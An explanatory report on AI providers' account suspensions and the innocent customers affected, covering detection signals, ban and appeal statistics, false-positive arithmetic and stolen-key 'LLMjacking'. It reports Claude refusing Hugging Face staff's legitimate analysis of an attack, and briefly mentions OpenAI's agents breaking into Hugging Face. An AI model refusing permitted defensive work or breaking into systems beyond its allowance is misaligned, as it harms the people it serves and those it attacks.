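# Harm to innocent customers when AI providers suspend accounts for misuse

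## How AI providers act against misuse, and which innocent customers are affected

Companies that sell access to AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, routinely cut customers off for fraud, hacking, reselling access and other misuse. A provider may lift a suspension after review, but a ban is permanent unless an appeal succeeds. Anthropic (2026) counted 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of the year, and reversed about 42,000 bans on appeal in the same months. Some people who lose access did nothing wrong. The provider may have mistaken them for abusers, or a thief may have used their account. Others work for a company that the provider has cut off, or use that company's product.

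On 28 November 2026 a developer who goes by Noah posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. According to Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, this happened while he was trying to complete the identity check required to use the models in Antigravity, Google's AI coding app. In its notice, Google accused him of using several accounts to get round its policies and suggested that a bot had created this one, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*. Noah later said he had triggered the fraud detection by activating a trial after a long period of inactivity. Google restored the account within a day. It called the suspension "a mistake on our part", blamed its automated defences against account hijacking, and said AI use had nothing to do with it. By then millions of people had seen the post and a Google DeepMind employee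 had publicly promised to fix the problem. Sharma points out that most people in Noah's position have only the appeal form.

### What hangs from one account

The number of people harmed by a mistaken suspension depends on what relies on the account. A private subscriber has one login and one set of conversations, although with Google the same login may also open the person's email and photos. Business accounts have several levels. At OpenAI, the customer's "top-level account" is called an organisation, and it can contain up to 2,000 projects by default. OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform* describes projects as the place where a company decides who may use which models, how fast, and at what cost. Each project has members and API keys. An API key is a secret string that lets software use the customer's account and charges the usage to it.

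End users are people who use a customer's product but have no contract with the provider, such as visitors typing into a shop's chatbot. Thousands of visitors may reach the model through one key, and the provider sees all their requests as coming from the shop. The shop can change this by attaching a code to each request that shows which end user sent it. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* calls this code a safety identifier and recommends making it by scrambling a username or email address, so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning who they are.

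Some people reach AI providers through intermediaries. Vercel, a hosting company, runs a gateway that forwards its customers' requests to several AI providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that customers can send codes identifying individual users through the gateway to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so that a provider can act against one person instead of "all of your team's traffic". Proxy resellers open accounts under false names or buy stolen keys, then sell the access, often to people in countries the provider does not serve. One person or several hundred strangers may be using a reseller's account.

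### From signal to ban

AI providers detect misuse from what people ask for and how their accounts behave. They screen requests with classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text by risk, and they look for connections between accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists matching internet addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and traffic that rises and falls in step across supposedly separate accounts. These connections matter because a single request may not reveal misuse. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking its model, Claude, to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The innocent customers most likely to be flagged this way are presumably those whose accounts happen to look coordinated with others.

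Providers differ in what they do after a flag. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, has described four steps for that service. It classifies content, then looks for patterns in how often and how severely a customer's requests trigger the classifier. Its employees may then read the flagged material and confirm or correct the judgement, and finally Microsoft notifies the customer and takes action. According to Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring*, customers approved for "modified abuse monitoring" are exempt from the human review. The exemption protects their confidentiality but removes the stage at which a person might notice that the classifier was wrong.

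OpenAI's sequence for requests that look dangerous, at present mainly in biology and chemistry, runs on a clock. OpenAI's *Safety checks* sets it out for GPT-5 and mentions no human reviewer along the way:

1. A classifier sorts each request by risk.
2. If an organisation repeatedly reaches the high thresholds, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email.
3. If the requests go on past a set period, usually seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model.

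OpenAI treats customers who send safety identifiers more gently. It may first hold back a reply to one end user while it runs more checks, and if it is highly confident of a violation, it blocks only that identifier. This is better for everyone else in the organisation but worse for an end user blocked by mistake, because OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". The app maker may not learn what the person did, either. According to OpenAI's *Safety* reference page, the record it makes available for such a case lists the notice as either a "warning" or a "deactivation", and the field for the reason may be empty.

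Providers have some measures between a warning and a ban. OpenAI may limit which models an organisation can use. Anthropic may demand proof of identity when it sees signs of resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and it bans accounts that fail the check. Anthropic also warns customers, but it bases warnings for API customers on thresholds measured across the entire API account. One careless team in a company can therefore push the account over a threshold for every other team that uses it.

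The most serious misuse leads directly to a ban. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* commits the company to revoking access immediately once it finds a bannable offence, which may include closing the user's other accounts. Users can appeal only after losing access.

### The grounds for cutting someone off

Anthropic's appeals page lists three reasons for a ban: repeated violations of the usage policy, creating an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service. The last reason covers many kinds of conduct, including payment fraud and unauthorised resale.

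Usage policies set out what customers may not do with the model. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat et al., 2026) compared the rules that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. All five prohibited illegal activity, incitement to violence, endangering children and "platform abuse", which commonly meant breaking through safeguards or getting round a ban. Other rules differed between providers. For example, only Anthropic and OpenAI had specific terms on developing weapons, and only Anthropic had them on critical infrastructure. Davidson and colleagues also found wording so vague that researchers had to guess whether borderline work was allowed. A security researcher or psychologist can therefore break a provider's rules in good faith, even with work that another provider would accept.

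Regional restrictions raise a different problem because the provider has to infer where someone is, or whom they work for, from indirect evidence. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who said they had lost their Claude accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause. If it was, the New Zealand subscriber lost access because of a passport, even though the ground given on Anthropic's appeals page is the location where the account was created.

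The last major ground is distillation, the industry's term for copying a model through its outputs. A developer sends a strong model huge numbers of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. Labs legitimately distill their own models, but covertly distilling a competitor's takes a great many accounts, which is where distillation overlaps with payment fraud and resale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of extracting over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report from its threat intelligence team, attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone.

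These proxy networks are the best argument providers have for acting broadly. One proxy service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers to make detection harder. If Anthropic closes one such account, another replaces it. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. So Anthropic now tries to trace the activity to an organisation and act against everything connected with it, instead of banning proxy accounts one at a time.

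The reasoning is hard to fault, but it means a provider can suspend an account because it shares addresses, cards and timing with others, whatever its holder typed. In its September report, Anthropic says Alibaba's accounts used residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards to hide. Many people use the same tools simply to protect their privacy. No provider publishes how much weight it gives each signal, understandably, because the networks would read it too, and outsiders can only guess how often this overlap gets an innocent customer suspended.

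### What enforcement prevents

Despite these costs, providers have real harm to prevent, some of it serious. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic found a French-speaking hacktivist using Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, along with the software companies that serve them. The attacker broke into at least four websites through a previously unknown weakness in WordPress, a popular publishing system, and took about 140,000 records, including users' political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. The attacks ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, so every request was made in a legitimate customer's name and billed to that customer. Cutting off the keys stops an attack like this, but it also stops whatever the keys' owners had built on them.

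In the second example, a scam, a China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps, which it advertised as fully human, and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 artificial personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people, who paid to keep messaging. Some of them told the personas about serious illness or acute distress. Anthropic notes that the deception could not be seen in any single conversation, because the instructions read like those of an ordinary role-play app. A filter that judged each message separately would have missed it. Anthropic had to look at accounts together to find the scheme and ban them together to end it. The bans covered many throwaway organisations and the accounts that the studio's employees held directly.

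Both cases come from Anthropic, the company that did the banning, which says that it picked the most notable ones and that they are not typical misuse. They are good evidence of what a well-aimed ban can stop, but poor evidence about the average ban among 11.4 million. Banned users also sometimes return. In another case from the same report, an operator who supplied Claude to researchers in unsupported regions was back within days of losing every account. The same ban may well affect an ordinary customer more, because they usually have only one identity, while someone who sells access for a living keeps spares.

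### Four kinds of innocent customer

Enforcement wrongly affects four groups of people. Two of these groups are not strictly customers, because they have no account of their own or are only members of someone else's, but they also lose access.

**Misidentified customers** broke no rule, and nobody else misused their accounts. Noah is one of them. Their suspensions are called false positives and can result from a misjudged signal or a malfunction. On 5 June 2026, OpenAI acknowledged on its status page that a fault had caused it to suspend some users, and said it was restoring their access and resolving the effects on subscriptions and credits. Pingoru's *OpenAI incident* (2026) preserves the messages, which show that the explanation came almost two hours after OpenAI first reported that it was investigating.

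**Hijacked customers** are those whose account or key an outsider used. The provider is right that misuse took place but has misidentified, or not yet identified, who is responsible. Because the misuse was real, the suspension does not count as a false positive, however unjust it may feel to the victim. The provider had to stop the traffic, but what it owes the owner afterwards is a separate matter.

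**The colleague** belongs to an organisation that the provider has suspended because of something another member did, or seemed to do. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, an employee of an agricultural technology company, posting as alpinisme, described about 70 people waking up one Monday to emails saying that Anthropic had suspended their Claude accounts. The email included a link for a personal appeal, so the writer assumed that the ban was personal and searched their own recent activity for a cause. They learned that it covered everyone when colleagues compared notes on Slack. The company's administrators had received no warning. Providers can also suspend an organisation by mistake, as Anthropic apparently did in April 2026 when it suspended the 60-odd accounts of a company called Belo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026).

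**End users and clients** are affected when the maker of a product they depend on loses access. When OpenAI stops an organisation's requests, every feature built on them stops too, and the people using those features may not know that OpenAI was involved. They are also the worst placed to object. Anthropic's appeal form, for example, requires logging in with the banned account, which end users don't have.

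### Fault, negligence and connection

Many customers are neither clearly abusers nor clearly one of these four, so it helps to separate fault, negligence and mere connection. Someone is at fault if they did what the rules forbid. Someone is negligent if they did nothing forbidden but failed to take ordinary care, and so allowed another person's misuse. Someone is merely connected if they only share an organisation, an app or a network with a wrongdoer.

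Customers who break a rule unknowingly do not fit neatly into this scheme. In *Account Disabled (403 ToS) After Unknowingly Using OpenClaw* (2026), a post on a Google developer forum, a paying subscriber described losing access to Gemini coding tools after connecting OpenClaw, a third-party program, through the Antigravity login, which Google's terms forbid. The subscriber had found the program through online tutorials and thought the integration was legitimate. By this description, the subscriber did break the terms, so Google did not suspend the wrong person. The subscriber's ignorance seems to be a reason for a warning and a second chance, but not for reversing the finding of a breach.

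Put more plainly, ignorance is a good reason for a warning and a second chance, but the breach still happened.

Developers often publish API keys by mistake. Anthropic says that fraudulent resellers get most of their stolen access from legitimate customers who left keys or login tokens exposed in public code, mobile apps, websites or chatbots. Criminals search for these systematically, and one operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for secrets. Developers who expose their keys are victims of hijacking, but they are also negligent. Pasting a key into a public page is a worse lapse than losing one to an attacker who tricks a company's test system into revealing it, which also happened in 2026. The degree of negligence also depends on how the developer responds. OpenAI tells customers to revoke an exposed key promptly and replace it. A developer who learns of the leak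 but chooses to leave the key working for another fortnight starts to look at fault.

A buyer who did not know that a cheap reseller was using stolen access is harder to classify. The buyer has no contract with the provider for that access and is an end user of a fraudulent customer. When the provider closes the reseller's accounts, the buyer loses something the reseller had no right to sell, much as someone who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith may have to hand it back. The buyer therefore has a complaint against the reseller but hardly any against the provider. Whether the buyer was negligent depends mostly on the warning signs, and a steep discount from an unknown website is a fairly strong one.

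But some buyers had no warning. Anthropic found that Moonshot, a Chinese lab, was secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Those customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi, and their only link to the fraud was that Moonshot had routed their requests through it. Another group that Anthropic tracked sold "cheap Claude" that was in fact a different model. Its software also stole the buyers' Anthropic logins, which the group then sold to other resellers. If Anthropic later detects abuse on one of those logins and bans the account, it would be punishing a customer who had paid properly and whose login was stolen.

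The remaining case is the app maker who did not police the app's end users. OpenAI makes the maker responsible for doing so, but ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Usage Policies*, a third-party commentary, notes that the policy does not define which safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI advises makers to have people register and log in, and perhaps to ask for a credit card or an identity document. Safety identifiers are "recommended but not required". A maker can therefore meet every firm requirement and still lose the whole organisation's access because of a few users, which makes it hard to tell negligence from bad luck.

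An app maker whose traffic looks the same a week after a warning email is hard to describe as merely careless, provided that the email reached somebody and gave them enough to act on. The same is true of a maker who lets a blocked user straight back in under a new name, since OpenAI expects makers to have controls against that. The app's other end users are innocent whatever the maker did, because they could not see the warning or stop the person who caused it.

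## False positives: what ban and appeal figures can show

A single case proves that a provider can make a mistake, but not how common such mistakes are. Two numbers measure that, and people often confuse them, although they can differ greatly. The false positive rate is the share of innocent accounts that a provider flags, and it is the number an innocent customer needs to judge their own risk. The other number is the share of flagged accounts that are innocent. It matters most to the provider's staff, who have to decide how far to trust a flag.

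Suppose a provider has 100 million accounts, 1% of them abusive, and its detector flags 95% of the abusive accounts and 0.5% of the innocent ones. It would flag 950,000 abusive accounts and 495,000 innocent ones, so about 34% of its flags would be wrong. Despite the detector's low error rate on innocent accounts, this share is high because innocent accounts outnumber abusive ones by 99 to 1.

More generally, if *p* is the abusive share of accounts, *d* the share of abusers that the detector catches and *f* the false positive rate, the share of flags that are wrong is

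*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]

The table keeps the same detector and changes only how common abuse is.

| Abusive share of accounts | Abusers flagged | Innocent accounts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95,000 | 499,500 | 84% |
| 1% | 950,000 | 495,000 | 34% |
| 10% | 9,500,000 | 450,000 | 4.5% |

The number of innocent customers flagged hardly changes from row to row. A provider with a lot of abuse on its service can therefore truthfully say that nearly all its flags are correct, even though it flags about as many innocent customers as a provider whose flags are mostly wrong.

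A provider can lower the 34% share of wrong flags by building a better detector or by having people check the flags. To bring the share down to 5% in the middle row, a better detector would have to flag no more than about one innocent account in 2,000. If reviewers instead cleared 90% of the flagged innocent accounts and mistakenly released 5% of the abusers, the share would also fall to about 5%, but they would first have to review 1.4 million accounts.

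Outsiders don't know which row any real provider is in. The closest published figure comes from Anthropic's 2026 share-sale filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports the company's estimate that customers who broke its rules brought in 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. Their share of customers may be quite different, because one busy reseller may spend as much as hundreds of ordinary subscribers, while a fraudulent free account spends nothing.

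### Anthropic's bans, appeals and reversals

Every six months, Anthropic publishes rounded totals of accounts banned, appeals received, and bans overturned on appeal. The percentages below are calculated from those totals.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturns | Appeals as a share of bans | Overturns as a share of appeals | Overturns as a share of bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 0.14% |
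| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Between the last two periods, bans rose almost eightfold, appeals rose at a similar rate, and overturned bans rose about 25-fold. An appeal made in early 2026 was roughly three times as likely to succeed as one made in 2025.

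Anthropic does not explain the jump or break the totals down by reason. It may have banned more people by mistake, its reviewers may have become more careful or more lenient, or the mix of bans may have changed. A change in how Anthropic describes the figures cannot explain the jump on its own. Since mid-2025 the description has covered breaches of its terms of service and supported-region rules as well as its usage policy, but this wording already applied to the second half of 2025, when only 3.3% of appeals succeeded. The campaign against resellers and distillers is a likelier cause of the extra bans. It could also have caused some of the extra reversals, if tracing accounts through shared cards and addresses led to bans on innocent customers. This is a guess, which a breakdown by reason would confirm or rule out.

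### The people who never appealed

Neither of the last two columns is a reliable estimate of Anthropic's error rate, because the conditions that would make them accurate are very unlikely. The 0.37% would be right if every wrongly banned person had appealed and the reviewers had decided every case correctly. The 10.6% would be right if the people who appealed were a fair sample of everyone Anthropic banned.

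Many banned accounts are disposable. A proxy service that runs 20,000 fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal each ban, so such accounts raise the number of bans but add few appeals. Many innocent people also never appeal. They may have had little to lose on the free plan, or found it quicker to open another account or switch to a competitor.

Reviewers make mistakes too. They may restore a persuasive abuser or turn down an innocent customer who cannot prove that they didn't break the rules. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to suspend or terminate access if it suspects a violation, so a reviewer who asks only whether the suspicion was reasonable can uphold a ban on someone who did nothing wrong. A reversal doesn't always mean the ban was a false positive, either. Some may go to owners of hijacked accounts, where the misuse was real, and some may be second chances for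 people who did break a rule.

The next table shows how much the estimated number of accounts that Anthropic wrongly banned depends on how many of the users affected didn't appeal. It assumes that all 42,000 overturns in early 2026 corrected false positives.

| Share of wrongly banned holders who appealed | Wrong bans if reviewers restored all of them | Wrong bans if reviewers restored half of them |
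|---|---|---|
| 100% | 42,000 (0.37% of bans) | 84,000 (0.74%) |
| 50% | 84,000 (0.74%) | 168,000 (1.5%) |
| 20% | 210,000 (1.8%) | 420,000 (3.7%) |
| 10% | 420,000 (3.7%) | 840,000 (7.4%) |
| 3.5%, the same as all banned holders | 1.2 million (10.6%) | 2.4 million (21%) |

The published totals are consistent with anywhere from 42,000 wrong bans to more than two million. The estimate in the bottom row is probably too high, because it assumes that a subscriber with two years of work in an account is no more likely to appeal than a reseller with thousands of spares. The estimate in the top row is certainly too low. If between a fifth and a half of the wrongly banned appealed, Anthropic wrongly banned between 84,000 and 420,000 accounts in six months, but the published data don't support that range over a wider one.

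Even a correct percentage could mislead, because banning more disposable accounts lowers it when the number of wrong bans stays the same. If resellers and distillers had registered 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts in bulk, 84,000 wrong bans would be 0.74% of all bans, but 6% of the 1.4 million that fell on everybody else.

### Comparisons with other providers and platforms

Social media offers a rough comparison. The EU's Digital Services Act gives users a right to challenge platforms' moderation decisions, and according to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. That is nearly three times Anthropic's latest rate, but the difference doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes. Anthropic's reviewers may be harder to convince, since platforms mostly moderate posts, and restoring a post is a much smaller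 step than reopening an account to someone the provider suspects of fraud.

Most of the figures OpenAI publishes have no bearing on wrongful bans. *Trust & transparency* lists 620 government requests for data other than content and 146 for content in the first half of 2026, along with 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child abuse material. OpenAI's reports under the Digital Services Act are more relevant, because the act requires providers to describe their moderation, including complaints and the use of automated tools. The 2024 report covers ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI terminated for content-related violations. That count leaves out accounts closed for other reasons, such as payment fraud, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 11.4 million.

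Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) is also narrower in scope than the company's half-yearly totals, covering only certain features of Claude.ai between May and December 2025. Its overview explains that several versions of Claude run at once, each looking for one kind of harm. The overview gives no error rate for them, and the numbers are in separate data templates.

OpenAI may soon have to disclose more, because the European Commission placed ChatGPT in the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). How much more it discloses will depend largely on how the Commission supervises it over the coming months.

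Providers' detailed studies of the accounts they ban don't help measure false positives. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two thirds had used Claude to prepare attacks, such as by writing malware, and 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had already broken into. Anthropic chose these accounts because it had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques thoroughly. A security student banned over a few odd-looking requests would be unlikely to leave that much detail, so this selection almost guarantees that the sampled accounts were guilty. The sample is also tiny, equal to less than 0.06% of Anthropic's bans in the second half of 2025 alone.

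In the study, the least skilled attackers used about 16 distinct techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, so counting techniques barely separated them. Whether someone used a chat window, the API or a coding tool also made no difference to their risk level. Since these signals couldn't rank attackers Anthropic had already identified, there is little reason to expect them to distinguish a beginner's attack from a student's homework.

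### System faults

Some false positives have nothing to do with the customer's behaviour. The clearest example is the June 2026 fault at OpenAI. *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), from Pulsetic's third-party log of service problems, lists it as a minor incident lasting two hours and 42 minutes. It affected logins and several versions of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI emailed the owners of the restored accounts, but its status notice did not give the cause or the number of accounts.

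Such faults are easy to miss in totals like those Anthropic publishes. A provider that notices its own error and restores everyone at once has no appeals or overturns to report. Google's reversal in Noah's case might not have appeared in a count of appeals either. So even a complete record of overturns would leave out some mistakes that a provider has admitted.

A detector that wrongly flags 0.5% of innocent accounts spreads its errors over the year, whereas a bad software update can hit thousands of people in one afternoon and nobody for the rest of the year. An annual average doesn't show that difference. Customers are probably better off when the errors come in a burst, because a burst is conspicuous and the provider has an obvious reason to fix it.

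### Legitimate work that resembles abuse

The errors that are harder to fix occur when a classifier correctly identifies what a request contains but wrongly classifies the customer as misusing the service. Anthropic's usage policy partly acknowledges this, stating that "encountering a block does not by itself indicate a violation". Providers have to decide how many blocks or flags amount to a violation.

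A ban threshold based on a fixed number of flags puts innocent customers at greater risk the more they use a service. If a classifier wrongly flags one harmless request in 10,000, a customer who sends 10,000 harmless requests has a 63% chance of at least one flag, so a provider that banned at the first flag would ban most such customers. Requiring five flags cuts that customer's risk to about one in 270. But a customer who sends 100,000 harmless requests would get ten flags on average and almost certainly reach the threshold. Providers therefore need to consider the rate of flags as well as the count.

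This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, which would make repeated flags good evidence of guilt. For some customers, the errors aren't independent. Someone who reverse-engineers software for a living sends requests that all look alike, so a classifier that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next fifty. Because those errors have the same cause, the repeated flags are nearly worthless as evidence, and no threshold protects that customer.

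The best-known recent case fits this pattern, although much of the evidence comes from the person banned. On 23 October 2026 a security researcher who posts as log4j said that OpenAI had deactivated their account for "Cyber Abuse" and that they had lost about $500 of credit. log4j said they had only been reverse engineering their own 2025 Samsung television, which means working out how its finished software operates, and had never used OpenAI's models to find malicious vulnerabilities or write attacks. They had published details of the project two days earlier. *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, says that three days after the ban an OpenAI researcher known as roon wrote that such blocks were mostly accidental, that the boundary was hard to draw, and that Codex had never prohibited reverse engineering. On 3 November log4j posted a screenshot of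 an email in which OpenAI apologised, said it had "incorrectly deactivated" the account, and restored it.

If the email is genuine, and there seems to be no particular reason to doubt it, OpenAI has conceded the mistake but not confirmed its cause. 新智元 notes that the email did not mention reverse engineering or any change of policy. 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), another Chinese report, places the statement about never having banned reverse engineering in the email, apparently confusing it with roon's post. Puri (2026), writing for the International Business Times UK, also reports that OpenAI called the Codex blocks accidental. It is fair to conclude that OpenAI's systems were stopping some legitimate reverse engineering, and this is likely why log4j was suspended. Only OpenAI has the records that would show whether anything else in the account looked suspicious.

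Safeguards can also mistake people defending against an attack for attackers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Claude to analyse the attack. According to 新智元, the safeguards treated analysing the attack code and logs as an attack, and Claude refused many of the requests. The staff switched to an open model on their own machines and used it to reconstruct a timeline of about 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Nobody lost an account, but a provider that counts blocked requests towards a ban would have counted many against the victim of the attack.

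### The November closures

On 7 and 8 November 2026, many people said online that OpenAI had closed their accounts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Users Report Closures of Free API, Shared Team and Pro Accounts* (2026) describes the reports as unverified. Most of the people it mentions said they had received no email and learned of the closure when they tried to log in. One said they had used a Pro account for five years.

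The complaints came mostly from groups that OpenAI had reason to look at. 机器之心 lists people who had sold free API credits, shared a subscription, bought one at the lower prices in countries such as Turkey or Egypt, or had accounts with student verification. It also found users who said they had done none of this, including one who said they had only used the free version to read academic papers. 第一财经's *突然大规模封号，ChatGPT回应* (2026) adds that some users blamed a supposed link to accounts that OpenAI had already banned. A few days earlier, OpenAI had begun limiting how many paid accounts could share one device or payment card, and many users assumed the closures were the next step. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its support account replied that it could not handle appeals on a public forum, directed people to the appeal link or form, and gave no reason for the closures.

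OpenAI quite possibly closed many accounts that weekend, including some that belonged to innocent people, but the posts cannot show how many. A reseller has every reason to claim innocence in public, and people who still have their accounts rarely post about it. 机器之心 found one blogger with several untouched accounts, but individual reports are weak evidence in either direction.

Counting complaints on a larger scale may not help. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found 575,000 about harm from AI. After an early version of the search picked up too many irrelevant posts, they told the model to exclude posts with only generic complaints about account access. The data therefore probably leave out people who wrote only "they banned me for no reason."

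### What a random sample of bans would add

All these figures depend on who complained or on which cases a provider chose to study. A provider could avoid both problems by picking bans at random, including those that customers never appealed, and having people who took no part in the original decisions review each one.

The sample does not need to be large. Suppose Anthropic sampled 1,000 of its 11.4 million bans and found that ten were wrong. The true share of wrong bans would very likely be between about 0.5% and 1.8%, or roughly 55,000 to 210,000 accounts. That range is wide, but far narrower than any the appeal figures allow. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the same six months, so reviewing 1,000 more cases would add about 0.25% to the caseload.

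Two of the researchers on Rowe and colleagues' Reddit filter checked by hand 50 random posts that the model had flagged and 50 that it had not. They found that 30% of the flagged posts had been flagged wrongly, and the team published the figure. Nobody lost an account because of the filter's mistakes, so it is a little odd that the same check is not standard for bans, where a mistake can take away a customer's account.

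A simple random sample of bans would consist mostly of throwaway accounts, if those are as common as they seem. Auditors should therefore sample banned paying customers and banned organisations separately, and report the results by the reason for the ban. To estimate the false positive rate, which is the share of innocent accounts that are banned, they would also need the number of innocent accounts on the service. That means sampling accounts that the provider did not ban and looking for abusers it missed.

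Deciding who was innocent is difficult. An auditor who reads log4j's requests can see somebody dissecting a television's software, but may not be able to tell whose television it is or what they plan to do with the result. Some accounts will have left almost nothing to examine. Auditors should count these cases separately instead of assuming the original decision was right. If ten bans in a thousand are clearly wrong and another 60 are impossible to judge, the false positive rate for that sample is between 1% and 7%. Auditors would also need a separate category for hijacked accounts.

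## Hijacked accounts: telling a victim from an abuser

On a hijacked account the misuse is real, but the customer did not commit it. That makes an unjust ban harder to spot than a false positive. A provider can often correct a false positive by rereading the requests more carefully, as someone reading log4j's requests might see that they concerned a television. Rereading a hijacked account's requests only confirms that they were harmful. The provider has to work out who sent them, but they all arrived with the customer's own credentials.

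A provider can fix a mistaken ban just by restoring the account, but restoring a hijacked account may also let the thief back in. The provider has to readmit the customer and shut out the thief while both have the same credentials.

### How LLMjacking works

LLMjacking is the theft of access to AI models, for the thief's own use or for resale. Sysdig, a cloud security company, described an early case in 2024. The thieves broke into a server through a known software flaw, stole cloud credentials from it and used them to target ten AI services. They meant to sell the access to other criminals while the owner of the cloud account paid.

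The trade has since become more organised. It still starts with a stolen credential, such as an API key, a cloud login or the cookie that keeps a browser signed in. The thief often passes it to a proxy reseller, which forwards its buyers' requests through whichever credentials still work. Unit 42, the threat research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls these services "transfer stations". *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google has seen a "division of labor" between the people who break in and the people who resell the access.

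Victims often find out late because of how providers charge. Providers bill by the token, a small chunk of text, and according to Unit 42, many set no usage limit and total the charges only at the end of a billing cycle.

Many of a proxy service's buyers are ordinary developers looking for a discount, so much of the traffic on a stolen key may be harmless in itself. To the provider, the account looks like that of a customer who has become very popular or is reselling access, so a hijacked customer can look guilty of resale even when none of the requests breaks a content rule.

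### What the 2026 findings say about scale

Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2 November 2026) presents findings from Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, its incident response business. Mandiant had worked on several LLMjacking cases that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific. Some victims incurred more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a day, and at some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves. The cases involved several cloud and AI providers, according to *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026).

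Markovic (2026) reports in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* that a thief who supplied stolen keys to a resale service called Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, which cost the victim nearly a million dollars. A company that checked its spending every morning could have lost the whole sum between two checks.

Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it says are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs between $100 and $250. Google's researchers infer that it can profit only by using stolen keys. They also think the outages it announced probably happened when victims discovered the theft and revoked their keys.

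Unit 42 has seen similar losses. In some of its cases, thieves found accidentally exposed credentials and were using them in a transfer station within minutes, and the charges reached nearly a million dollars before anyone contained the theft. Unit 42 says victims have very little recourse to recover the money and that a small business could go bankrupt.

These cases show how bad a hijacking can be, but not how common hijackings are. Companies call in Mandiant or Unit 42 when the loss is large, and both firms sell protection against such attacks. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports 35,000 attack sessions, an average of 972 a day, connected to a marketplace that resold access to more than 30 providers. But those sessions include scans and tests of exposed AI systems, and one attacker can produce thousands of them without hijacking an account.

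*Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader study of a neighbouring problem. Hou and colleagues searched GitHub, the main site for sharing code, for projects that turn free access to chatbots and coding tools into an API that other programs can use. They found 513 projects, drawing on 64 AI services. Of these projects, 93% dated from 2026, though that may slightly overstate the growth because GitHub or the developers may have taken down older ones. The study left out projects that rely solely on paid subscriptions or developer keys, so its count doesn't show how many paying customers have had a key stolen. It mentions stolen credentials as one of several ways to get free access.

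The study still shows how common this kind of software has become. The most popular project had 75,841 stars on GitHub, which are roughly like bookmarks. About a fifth of the routes to a model that the researchers traced could choose or rotate between several accounts. Providers therefore have to find thieves among many people who run similar tools to avoid paying, and others whose reasons may be entirely legitimate.

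None of these studies reports how many hijacked customers were then suspended, the number that would matter most for this subject.

### Stolen keys in Anthropic's September report

According to Anthropic, a thief who obtains AI credentials can sell them, run attacks at someone else's expense, and conceal their own involvement, because the activity appears to be the owner's. This misattribution puts an innocent customer at risk of a ban.

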